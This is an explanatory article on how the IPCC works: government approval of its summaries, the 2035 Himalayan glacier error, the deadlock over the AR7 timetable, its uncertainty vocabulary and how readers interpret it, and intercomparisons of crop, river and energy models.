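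In a 2016 paper in *Science Advances*, Katharine Mach, Christopher Field and colleagues compared drafts of several summaries with the approved versions. They found that government review and approval usually lengthened the summaries, by 17 to 53%, but shortened politically sensitive passages on which governments could not agree. Field was an insider who had co-chaired a working group, but anyone can repeat the analysis because the drafts are public.

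The best-known case of governments cutting a summary dates from April 2014, when they met in Berlin to approve the one on mitigation. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who had helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates would agree to his section only if the authors removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable, and that almost 75% of the text went. Many of the delegates also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, which he saw as a conflict of interest. At the same session, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full report still contains this material, but far fewer people read it.

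Governments sometimes weaken a sentence instead of cutting it. According to press accounts of the 2007 session in Brussels, the authors had assigned "very high confidence" to the statement that warming was already affecting many natural systems, and Chinese and Saudi delegates wanted to lower this to "high confidence". The authors protested that their evidence supported the stronger wording, and the compromise was to give no confidence level.

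The Brussels case shows the limits of the authors' power. Because a summary has to be consistent with its chapters, authors can in effect veto a sentence that misstates the chapters, but they cannot make governments include a true one. Approval therefore protects readers quite well against false statements but poorly against omissions. Omissions are most likely where a finding bears on who should pay or who should cut emissions. They are less of a problem in summaries of the physical science, though governments have argued about those too.

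There is a good case for accepting this drawback. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments rarely question an approved summary when they meet in the UN climate talks, where decisions also require consensus. A delegate from an oil exporter cannot easily dismiss a sentence that her own government has agreed to. A panel of scientists writing alone could publish a sharper summary, but governments could then dismiss it as the scientists' opinion.

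### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's most embarrassing mistake was in a chapter, not a summary. The Asia chapter of the 2007 impacts volume stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the same rate. Many of these glaciers are more than a hundred metres thick and were losing well under a metre a year, so they could not melt that fast.

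The 2035 date came from a 2005 report by the environmental organisation WWF, which relied on a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. According to the next sentence in the chapter, the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000. Those figures seem to come from a 1996 estimate for all glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350.

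The review process should have caught this error. One reviewer noticed that the passage contradicted itself, since glaciers cannot both vanish and keep 100,000 square kilometres. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors left the passage essentially as it was, and the review editors did not insist on a change. In January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The claim never reached the summary for policymakers.

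### The 2010 review and what came of it

The error became public weeks after a leak of e-mails between climate scientists. In March 2010, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's committee, which reported that August, thought the process had been successful overall but wanted stronger management and stricter handling of review comments and sources. The governments adopted most of the proposals in 2010 and 2011, some in weaker form.

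| Proposal of 2010 | What the governments did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between sessions, with some members from outside | Set one up, without the outsiders |
| An executive director to run the secretariat | Kept the existing post of secretary |
| One term only for the chair | Agreed, but allowed exceptions |
| A conflict-of-interest policy | Adopted one |
| A label in the text for sources without peer review | Tightened the rules on such sources, without the label |
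| Stronger review editors | Issued new guidance for them |

The governments also agreed on a procedure for correcting errors and revised the rules on uncertainty terms. Under the present rules, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources. This rule would probably have kept out the 2035 claim, but only if somebody had traced the WWF report back to the magazine. The rules in force in 2007 already required authors to check such sources critically, but the checking failed. Authors have little time for it when their chapter has thousands of comments to answer.

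Errors of this size seem to be rare. The Dutch agency PBL reviewed the regional chapters of the 2007 volume and found several mistakes, none of which undermined the main conclusions. PBL itself had supplied one of them, the statement that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26%.

### Six sessions without a timetable

Governments have failed to agree a timetable for the IPCC's current assessment cycle, AR7, at every session since January 2024, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa. Robert Vautard, a French scientist who co-chairs the IPCC's physical science group, says that they usually approve one in minutes. By the time of the Lima session, the delay was already unprecedented, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

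The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement held every five years. The next one ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Most governments want all three volumes finished by then. A smaller group, most persistently India, Saudi Arabia and Russia, wants the volumes on impacts and mitigation to appear in 2029.

The IPCC is also under financial strain. The United States, its biggest funder, quit the organisation in January 2026. American scientists can still take part, because observer organisations may nominate them.

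Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that delegates at the session in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October could not agree on the timetable or a budget. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the meeting on the Friday evening and called it a "profound disappointment". Mediafax's *Reuniunea mondială privind încălzirea globală, suspendată pe termen nedeterminat* relays a Reuters report that many delegates from the poorest countries and small islands had to leave because the talks overran.

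The meeting did produce four possible timetables, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. The next table compares them with AR6's. The figures in brackets are the number of months from author selection (April 2018 for AR6, August 2025 for AR7) to each volume's approval.

| Timetable | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR6 as planned | April 2021 (36) | October 2021 (42) | July 2021 (39) |
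| AR6 as it happened | August 2021 (40) | February 2022 (46) | April 2022 (48) |
| AR7, option 1 | May 2028 (33) | July 2028 (35) | September 2028 (37) |
| AR7, option 2 | May 2028 (33) | September 2028 (37) | February 2029 (42) |
| AR7, option 3 | May 2028 (33) | April 2029 (44) | July 2029 (47) |
| AR7, option 4 | April 2028 (32) | July 2028 (35) | October 2028 (38) |

The scientists leading the working groups had proposed the timetable in option 1, and option 3 is the closest to what India and Saudi Arabia want.

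### The reasons on each side

India's delegates say they are concerned about whether scientists from developing countries can take part properly. Saudi Arabia's delegates cite overlapping reviews and the limited capacity of small government teams. India, Saudi Arabia and Russia also object to letting the UN negotiations set the schedule of a scientific body. Kenya, which has no oil exports to protect, also wants a timetable that lets developing countries take part. Researchers with little funding take longer to publish, and the assessment cannot include papers published too late.

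Governments on the other side argue that an assessment should be available when people need it. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter from ministers of 35 countries, who warned against separating UN policy from the scientific evidence. The poorest countries do not accept that a delay would help them. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reports that the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called it a "betrayal". UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* reports that nearly 120 of the 664 AR7 authors have signed an open letter promising to keep working and warning that an assessment published after the decisions it should inform cannot serve its purpose.

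Some people involved suspect that the appeal to inclusion is a pretext. Bart van den Hurk, who co-chairs the group on impacts, has said he thinks countries are slowing the process deliberately. Motives are hard to prove, but the timetables in the table offer some evidence. Critics of the scientists' timetable are right that it is shorter than the AR6 plan, by three months for physical science, seven for impacts and two for mitigation. But option 3 gives the mitigation authors eight months more than the AR6 plan did, and nearly as long as they eventually had after the pandemic delayed AR6. If time were the only concern, something close to option 2 would be enough. The AR6 authors also had three special reports competing for their attention, whereas AR7 has one, on cities.

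Delegates in Addis Ababa also discussed a more direct way to help developing countries take part, which was to pay for two representatives from each country instead of one. The secretariat thought this could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter, and the proposal failed along with the budget.

Under all four options, only the physical science volume would be ready before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, though the other volumes could still reach ministers before the summit. The options differ by only a month on the physical science volume, so the dispute hardly affects when governments will get a new assessment of climate models and climate sensitivity. Until then they have AR6, whose physical science volume excludes papers accepted after January 2021, including the satellite studies that have reopened the argument about models with high climate sensitivity.

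The governments met again online from 1 to 3 December. They agreed on a budget for 2027, which lets work on all the reports continue, and postponed the decision on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March 2027 (Øvrebø, *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp*, 2026). Øvrebø adds that governments routinely followed the scientists' advice on timing in earlier cycles. Skea called the mood encouraging (Nieuws.nl, *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027*, 2026).

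Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion piece by a long-standing IPCC author, blames the consensus rule, which a few governments can use to slow decisions. If consensus proves impossible on a procedural question, the IPCC can decide it under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes. Governments have not done this for the timetable. Their reluctance is understandable, because an assessment on which some members had been outvoted would lose some of the standing that approval gives it.

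### More papers than anyone can read

The growth of the literature is another problem, and more time would not solve it. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites a comparison of the studies in IPCC reports with all the climate studies in a large database. The first assessment cited the equivalent of 60% of the studies in the database, and AR6 about 15%. Some of the decline may be because authors have become more selective, but they cannot judge papers they have not seen. The reports have grown as well. Two of the main AR6 volumes have more than 2,000 pages and the other has more than 3,000.

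He proposes machine learning for the early stages of the work. Experts would still set the question. Software would then search databases by meaning as well as by keyword, sort the results and map them by topic. To sort the papers, experts would label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program would learn from it to label the rest.

Suppose a search finds 100,000 papers, of which 5,000 are relevant, and the program keeps 95% of the relevant papers and 10% of the others. The authors then have 4,750 relevant and 9,500 irrelevant papers to look at, instead of 100,000, but they miss 250 relevant ones. The reduction in reading is worth this loss if the 250 are a random selection. It is less worthwhile if they are mostly papers with unusual vocabulary, or from regions that the sample hardly covered, because assessments already tend to miss such papers.

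Al Khourdajie thinks the AI tools he reviews cannot do the main part of an assessment, because they cannot judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results, and they sometimes misrepresent their sources. He wrote in September 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, but an assessment still needs people who will answer for its judgements in front of governments. In his view, the IPCC could either build and run its own tools or only judge AI-made reviews that others have published.

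Buck and colleagues worry more about authority than about accuracy. In one scenario, the public comes to trust AI summaries more than human ones, and interest groups produce rival assessments from the same papers the IPCC uses. A group could submit one during the review and then complain that the IPCC authors had ignored it. In another scenario, the public turns against AI, and any use of it damages the report's reputation. Authors could reduce both risks by publishing a log of what the software did. Reviewers could then check the selection of papers, which they can hardly do now.

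Readers already put IPCC reports through chatbots, whatever the IPCC decides. Buck and colleagues fear that this will make the careful wording of uncertainty less precise. If a chatbot dropped "medium confidence" from the upper bound in the sentence on climate sensitivity, for example, readers would not know how confident the IPCC is in that bound.

A comprehensive IPCC policy on AI would need the consensus of its member governments, which have been unable to agree on a calendar. They are also behind on reviewing the IPCC's principles and procedures, which is supposed to happen every five years. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026) reports that in March governments left that review for future sessions.

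## Stating uncertainty in words and numbers that readers understand

Most readers see an IPCC finding as a sentence with a label such as "likely" or "medium confidence". These labels have fixed definitions. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current ones in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* so that all three working groups would describe uncertainty in the same way.

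### The two scales

Confidence is a verbal grade for how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". The two ratings do not determine the level, so one team may assign medium confidence to a finding with medium evidence and high agreement, and another may assign high. If the evidence is limited and the agreement low, authors should report those ratings and give no level.

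Likelihood terms are names for probability ranges. Authors may use them only when they can justify a probability from statistics, model results or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
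| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% probability is both "likely" and "extremely likely", and authors should pick the more informative term. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and authors must not use it to say that they don't know.

What authors may state depends on how much they know about a quantity:

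| What authors know | What they should state |
|---|---|
| The processes behind it are poorly known or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction or its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range for it | A probability for the range, if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or a range | A likelihood term, with high confidence behind it |
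| Its full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, with high confidence behind them |

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, and that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Authors also have to explain in the chapter how they reached each rating, so that a reviewer can challenge the reasoning.

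### One finding, step by step

The fifth assessment report (AR5, 2013) projected how much warmer the world would be in 2081–2100 than in 1986–2005 under RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario. The evidence was robust because it included basic physics, observed warming and dozens of models, and all the models showed strong warming. This justified high confidence in the finding, so the report could give a range for the warming.

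The middle 90% of the CMIP5 models warmed by 2.6 to 4.8 °C. If that spread covered all the uncertainty, the range would be "very likely" on the scale. It was rated only "likely", to allow for uncertainties that the models do not cover, such as errors they all share.

The downgrade changes the probabilities but not the printed numbers, so a reader who skips the word "likely" will miss it. With a normal distribution around the average warming of 3.7 °C, the original reading gives a 5% probability of warming above 4.8 °C. If "likely" means exactly 66%, with the rest split evenly, that probability rises to 17% and the 90% range widens to 1.8 to 5.6 °C.

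The size of the downgrade was partly due to the scale, which has no term that starts between 66% and 90%. Authors who thought the probability was about 80% had to round down to "likely" or write the number out. AR6 combined the models with other evidence and could call its 90% range for global warming "very likely".

### What readers understand

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as it intends. They recruited 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois, about 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences from the 2007 report and gave a best estimate, a lowest value and a highest value for the probability that the IPCC meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could look up the IPCC's table defining the terms at any time.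 Two others saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

Few readers in the first two groups interpreted the terms as the IPCC defines them. For "likely", 8% of readers without the table and 16% of those with it gave a range entirely within the IPCC's. For "very likely", the figures were 3% and 6%. Readers' best estimates were too close to 50%, especially for the strongest terms. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% infers a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, when the IPCC means at most 10%.

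Under this strict criterion, a reader who thought "likely" meant 60 to 85% counted as only partly consistent, though the difference would affect few decisions. The researchers had also rewritten four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which produced double negatives such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* and found that negative wording made readers' judgements worse. The results for the "unlikely" terms therefore probably overstate the problem, but the sentences with "likely" and "very likely" came from the report unaltered.

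*It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) reports that the group repeated the work in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. Readers' interpretations varied with their politics and their views on climate change, but printing numbers beside the words helped readers regardless of their views.

The largest study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014), covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Again, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item about the study, reports that it had 10,000 participants, and that 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, compared with 40% when they also saw the numbers. Adding numbers helped, but most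 readers still missed the intended meaning.

The IPCC's summaries explain the terms in a footnote, which resembles the look-up table in the first experiment. In advice to an IPCC meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) proposed putting numbers beside the words in the text and letting authors narrow the range when the data justify it, as in "likely (65–75%)". That would also have solved the rounding problem in AR5.

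Another option is to change the definitions to match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the scales of the IPCC and of the American and British intelligence services. The drawback for the IPCC is that "likely" would mean something different in new reports than in old ones, and readers often compare the two.

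### How authors use the scales

In the 2007 IPCC assessment, the working groups used different scales. The physical science group mostly gave likelihoods, the impacts group combined likelihood with confidence, and the mitigation group described evidence and agreement in words. The 2010 rules gave them a common vocabulary, but the physical science group still states far more probabilities than the others. This is partly reasonable, because researchers can run a climate model many times but can't do the same with a carbon tax. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch et al., 2026) discusses how authors who assess policies could apply the rules.

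Authors and readers also confuse confidence with likelihood, partly because the definition of confidence has changed. In 2007 "very high confidence" meant at least a nine in ten chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues later kept the wording but removed the number and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

AR6 uses both the likelihood and confidence scales for climate sensitivity, giving a very likely range that ends at 5 °C but only medium confidence in that upper bound. Readers can infer a chance of about 5% that the sensitivity exceeds 5 °C, but must then work out what medium confidence in that 5% means. The sensible interpretation is that the chance could well be larger. AR6 could instead have raised the upper bound until it warranted high confidence, which would have left readers with only the probability to interpret.

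Aven and Renn (2015), in *An Evaluation of the treatment of risk and uncertainties*, criticise the IPCC framework itself for defining risk too narrowly, as a function of probability and consequence. This definition works for a flood that recurs every few decades, but it helps little when the consequence is known only roughly and the probability is unknown.

Some researchers argue that spelling out every uncertainty makes IPCC reports sound more cautious than the science. Others see the opposite bias in the summaries. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* describes a preprint in which Galiani and colleagues had three language models compare about 114,000 pairs of claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. The claims became more severe between the technical summary, which is written for specialists, and the summary for policymakers. The shift was 4 to 13% of the maximum possible,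 or at most about a quarter of a point on the models' five-point scale from −2 to +2.

The shift is small and hard to interpret, and Pielke calls his findings preliminary because the data are not yet public. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes, and following that advice means emphasising the upper end more. An average score does not distinguish this emphasis from omitting the lower end, which would be a distortion.

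### Ice sheets and sea level

Sea level rise shows why severe outcomes are hard to report. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland. If warm water makes the edge of the ice retreat, the edge moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster, so retreat may cause further retreat. Some scientists also think that tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. Few models include cliff collapse, and experts disagree about whether it would happen at a large scale.

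The last three assessments dealt with rapid ice loss in different ways. Their baselines differ slightly.

| Report | Rise by about 2100, highest scenario | Treatment of rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Left out of the range, with a warning in the text |
| AR5 (2013) | 0.52–0.98 m, likely | Could add up to several tenths of a metre |
| AR6 (2021) | 0.63–1.01 m, likely | A separate figure approaching 2 m, with low confidence |

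The 2007 report stated that no upper bound could be given because the ice was too poorly understood. But a planner who looked only at the table of projections would have seen 0.59 m as the highest number.

In AR6, the summary for policymakers gives the likely range of sea-level rise with medium confidence. It adds that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150, cannot be ruled out under very high emissions because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities. The accompanying chart shows this possibility as a dashed line outside the shaded range. The estimates behind it came from a survey of experts and a model that includes cliff collapse. This approach follows the 2010 rules, under which authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern and should explain why they are presenting them.

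AR6's treatment is clearly better than omitting the outcome, but its wording can still mislead. "Low confidence" sounds like "improbable", but here it means that the evidence does not support a probability. AR6 also calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes, and its glossary applies the label even when the probability is "not well known". City planners who read the label literally may prepare for 1 m of sea level rise and treat 2 m as a remote possibility, although AR6 did not estimate how likely 2 m is.

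Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest making such findings clearer by rating confidence in the cause and the effect separately. Authors can have low confidence in whether the West Antarctic ice will collapse but very high confidence that a collapse would eventually raise sea level by metres.

Readers can also misinterpret the ordinary ranges. AR6's projections of sea-level rise by 2100 run from 0.28 m, the bottom of the range for the lowest scenario, to 1.01 m, the top of the range for the highest. Pielke points out that this combined range has no probability attached, since the scenarios have none, and that most non-specialists will not realise this.

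### Alternatives and their costs

Printing numbers beside the terms, where numbers exist, takes little space. Giving only numbers would avoid the vagueness of the words, and Mastrandrea and colleagues already prefer an explicit probability range when authors know enough to give one. But authors required to give a number for every finding would have to invent one for the ice sheets or leave that finding out. Numbers can also make a finding look more precise than the evidence supports.

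When authors have no probability for an outcome, they can write a storyline, a physically consistent account of how events could unfold. For example, warm water might thin an ice shelf, the glacier behind it might speed up, and the sea might pass a given level by a certain decade. Engineers can use the storyline to check whether a barrier would cope, and monitoring agencies can use it to learn which early signs to watch for. But a storyline does not help a finance ministry decide whether the barrier is worth its price. A vivid account may also seem more probable than it is, and authors have to choose which storylines to include.

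A single scale would be simpler than two. Medical reviewers use one called GRADE, lowering the certainty of a body of evidence for any of five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, and journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Indirect evidence would count heavily against climate projections. Rating each reason separately would also make the judgement easier to check than one based on the IPCC's broad categories of evidence and agreement.

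A single grade cannot replace separate scales for likelihood and confidence, because it would not distinguish between a 20% chance estimated from long records and a 20% chance that somebody guessed. Authors can widen a range to account for weak evidence, as they did for the warming projections in AR5. This works only if they can defend some range, which they could not do for rapid ice loss.

### Guidance for the current assessment

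The IPCC does not seem to have issued new rules on uncertainty for AR7. The physical science authors have already finished a first draft, which the IPCC (2026) opened to expert review from 10 August to 2 October. In February it held two methods workshops in Reading and expected their recommendations to guide authors.

The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for those workshops, which the IPCC has not formally endorsed, still treats the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. It suggests that GRADE could complement the note and that authors could use more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence. It also says that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. It does not propose printing the probabilities next to the words.

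## Intercomparison for crops, water, climate impacts and energy

The IPCC's volumes on impacts and mitigation state fewer probabilities than the one on physical science, partly because the models they draw on are harder to check. Crop and river modellers have borrowed common experiments and ensembles from climate science, while energy modellers were already comparing their models in the 1970s. Intercomparison works differently in each field, largely because some modellers learn the outcome sooner than others. A wheat modeller can learn it after one harvest and an epidemic forecaster within weeks, but an energy modeller may never get a clear answer.

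### Twenty-seven wheat models and four fields

A crop model simulates a field day by day. It uses the weather, the soil and the farmer's decisions to calculate how quickly the plants develop, how much light their leaves catch and how much of their growth becomes grain. Most studies of how climate change affects crops used a single model until researchers founded the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP), a collaboration of more than 60 institutions according to *Application of crop growth models in crop yield assessment*.

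In *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change*, Asseng, Ewert and colleagues (2013) compared 27 wheat models with field experiments in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia, as part of AgMIP's wheat pilot. The modellers first received the weather, soil, farming practices and dates of flowering and ripening, but not the yields. Their simulated yields varied widely, though the median was close to the measured yield at each site. The organisers then gave them the measurements to calibrate their models. More than half of the calibrated yields were within 13.5% of the measurements, which is about how much yields vary in ordinary field trials.

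Martre, Wallach and colleagues (2014), in *Multimodel ensembles of wheat growth*, analysed the blind stage in more detail. Measured yields ranged from 2.5 to 7.45 tonnes per hectare, and the average error in yield was 1.25. They ranked the models on ten variables, including yield, protein content, leaf area and soil water, and added up the ranks, so a lower score is better. The best single model scored 53, the mean of all the models 45 and the median 37. For yield alone, the median had the smallest absolute error but came fourth on relative error. Adding models beyond ten improved the results little, much as in climate ensembles.

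The models that predicted yield best did so partly because their errors cancelled out, so accurate yields did not show that a model simulated crop growth correctly. The top model simulated Dutch wheat that caught 51% of the sunlight around flowering, although the measured leaf area implies about 93%. It made up for this by turning up to 69% of the plant's mass into grain, more than the 62 to 64% that plant scientists consider possible. The second-best model also relied on offsetting errors.

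This was a fairer test than most climate models get, because nobody had used the four experiments to develop or calibrate any of the models. But it covered only four fields for one season each, and the modellers knew when the plants had flowered.

Asseng and colleagues then ran the models under a late-century climate with about twice the carbon dioxide. The simulated changes in yield had a standard deviation of 20 to 30% of their mean. Calibration reduced this spread by only 2 to 7%. Keeping only the half of the models that had best matched yields across the four sites increased it by about 2%. Selecting models reduced the spread only when the researchers picked the best half separately for each field, which nobody can do for a field without trials. In a mid-century scenario with 16 climate models, differences between wheat models contributed more to the uncertainty than differences between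 climate models.

Most of the disagreement came from temperature, especially above 3 °C of warming. Some models that included heat stress still simulated its effect badly. Asseng and colleagues called a projection robust if the range of results stayed within 13.5% of the mean, and estimated that this requires at least five models for warming of up to 3 °C. This criterion measures only agreement between models, so it would not detect an error that all of them shared.

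### Global yields in two rounds

AgMIP also runs crop models over the whole world, in grid cells about 55 km wide at the equator. The first round of projections, published in 2014, used seven crop models. The second, published in 2021, used twelve, each run with the output of five CMIP6 climate models. The table shows the projected change in global production between 1983–2013 and 2069–2099 under the highest emissions scenario. The last column gives the range of the middle half of the results.

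| Crop | 2014 round | 2021 round | Middle half, 2021 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | +1% | −24% | −38 to −7% |
| Wheat | +10% | +18% | −2 to +39% |
| Soybean | +15% | −2% | −21 to +17% |
| Rice | +23% | +2% | −15 to +12% |

Wheat gains because extra carbon dioxide helps it more than it helps maize and because warming lengthens the growing season in cold regions. These projections assume farmers change nothing, although switching varieties or crops could offset much of the loss. CMIP has since dropped the emissions scenario as implausible, but even under low emissions the maize projection moved from +5% to −6%.

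The change in maize projections comes mostly from the new crop models, not from the more sensitive CMIP6 climate models. The land where maize grows warms by 5.0 °C in the new round and 4.6 °C in the old one. With carbon dioxide held constant, the new crop models project a 30% harvest loss and the old ones 12%, or about 6% per degree of warming instead of 2.6%. At the old crop models' sensitivity, the extra warming would have raised the loss only to about 13%.

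The crop models' share of the total variance for maize fell from 97% to 69%, partly because the crop models agreed better, but also because the five climate models differed more than their predecessors. The share therefore depends on which five climate models the organisers choose.

By 2032, under the highest scenario, the projected average maize loss exceeds the normal variability of the simulations, whereas in the first round it did not do so this century. Actual harvests will be an imperfect check on this projection, because they will reflect farmers' changes to seeds and fertiliser as well as the climate.

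*Substantial Differences in Crop Yield Sensitivities Between Models* (2024) examines the source of the disagreement. The simulations covered 756 combinations of carbon dioxide (4 levels), temperature (7), water (9) and nitrogen fertiliser (3). Only four modelling groups ran all of them, so Müller, Jägermeyr and colleagues used emulators to fill the gaps for five more. The nine models reproduce past national yields about equally well, but the response to a single input often differs more between models than between regions. For example, a model that overestimates both the yield lost to heat and the yield gained from rain can match the past if hot years were also wet, but it will be wrong in a hot, dry future. Müller and colleagues want evaluators to test each response separately against dedicated experiments.

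Investors and governments also use crop and ecosystem models to make decisions about carbon markets and farm policy. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Ecosystem Modeling* (Guan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a badly built ensemble can give these users false confidence. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, so Guan and colleagues want scientists to compare the models with observations before combining them, and to use the results to choose and weight them.

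### From climate model to river

In the Inter-Sectoral Impact Model Intercomparison Project (ISIMIP), organisers correct known biases in the output of a few climate models and pass the same data to teams that model crops, rivers, forests, health and other sectors. Every impact model runs with data from every climate model, so analysts can separate disagreement among climate models from disagreement among impact models.

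Suppose two river models are each run with two climate models. With climate model A, the first river model projects a 10% fall in river flow and the second a 30% fall. With climate model B, they project falls of 20% and 40%. Changing the climate model shifts the projection by 10 percentage points and changing the river model shifts it by 20, so in this example the choice of river model matters twice as much as the choice of climate model.

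*Multimodel assessment of water scarcity under climate change* (2014) reports an intercomparison using eleven global river models and five climate models. On average across the models, warming of 2 °C above recent decades exposes roughly another 15% of the global population to a severe decrease in water resources. Both kinds of model contribute to the uncertainty, but the river models contribute more in many regions where water declines.

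In dry regions, small disagreements about rain or evaporation become large disagreements about river flow. Suppose a region receives 600 mm of rain a year and plants and soil return 500 mm to the air, leaving 100 mm for the rivers. If climate models disagree by 5% about future rain, that is 30 mm, or 30% of the river flow. If river models disagree by 10% about evaporation, that is 50 mm, or half the flow. River models can easily disagree by this much, because plants lose less water when carbon dioxide is high and some models leave this out.

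A chain of this kind can also understate climate uncertainty, because a handful of climate models cannot cover every plausible future. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (2026) reports very large differences between models in how drought changes across the world's breadbasket regions, even at the same 2 °C of global warming. A planner who sees only the average of five climate models would miss these differences. The paper adds that a few more independent models could reveal still more extreme outcomes.

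### The summer of 2003

Impact modellers can test their models separately by running them on recorded weather instead of climate model output, much as AMIP ran atmosphere models on recorded sea temperatures. *State-of-the-art global models underestimate impacts from climate extremes* (2019) describes such a test on the 2003 European heatwave and drought, which killed tens of thousands of people.

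Most of the models underestimated how extreme the effects were on crops, natural vegetation and heat-related deaths. They overestimated the effects on water resources and hydropower in some river basins. The spread between models was often large.

Averaging the models cannot correct this, because most of them err in the same direction. Economists who use them to estimate climate damage will probably underestimate the cost of extreme years, but one event in one region can't show by how much. Europe has also changed since 2003. France, for example, introduced a heat warning system the following year, so a model that reproduced the deaths of 2003 might overestimate deaths in a similar summer today.

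### Energy models since the 1970s

Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum began in 1976, when governments were worried about oil supplies and getting different advice from different models. Its organisers, who have always stressed insight over numbers, bring modellers together with officials and companies, give all the models the same assumptions about matters such as oil prices and growth, and try to explain why the results differ.

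The forum's first study, on energy and economic growth, showed how much can depend on a single parameter, the elasticity of substitution (σ). It measures how easily an economy can replace energy with other inputs, such as insulation. A simple version of the relation is

Y = [sE^r + (1 − s)]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is economic output and E is energy use, both relative to a baseline of 1, and s is the share of energy in total costs. Suppose s is 5% and energy use halves. Output falls by about 5% if σ = 0.5, but by about 30% if σ = 0.1. Two models that differ only in σ can therefore produce very different estimates of the harm from an energy shortage. Comparing them shows users which parameter to investigate, but not its correct value.

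The forum later turned to climate policy, and its scenarios went into the collections that the IPCC assesses. These collections now draw on many projects and include many more scenarios than the few that CMIP organisers choose for climate models.

### Vetting the AR6 scenarios

For AR6, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) collected scenarios from modelling teams around the world. IPCC authors then narrowed the collection in steps.

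| Stage | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| All scenarios collected, including national and sectoral ones | 3,131 |
| Scenarios for the whole world | 2,266 |
| Scenarios that passed vetting | 1,686 |
| Scenarios with enough emissions data to estimate warming | 1,202 |

The vetting compared each scenario with recent history. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2019, for example, had to be within 20% of the recorded 37.6 billion tonnes, or about 30 to 45 billion. The tolerance for solar and wind power was 50%. About a quarter of the global scenarios failed. The last step removed nearly 500 more because they lacked data. Missing data is weak evidence of poor quality, and this step probably favours large models that report every greenhouse gas.

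These checks rule out scenarios that are already wrong about the present, but they are weak evidence about 2050 because a scenario that starts out accurate can still become unrealistic later.

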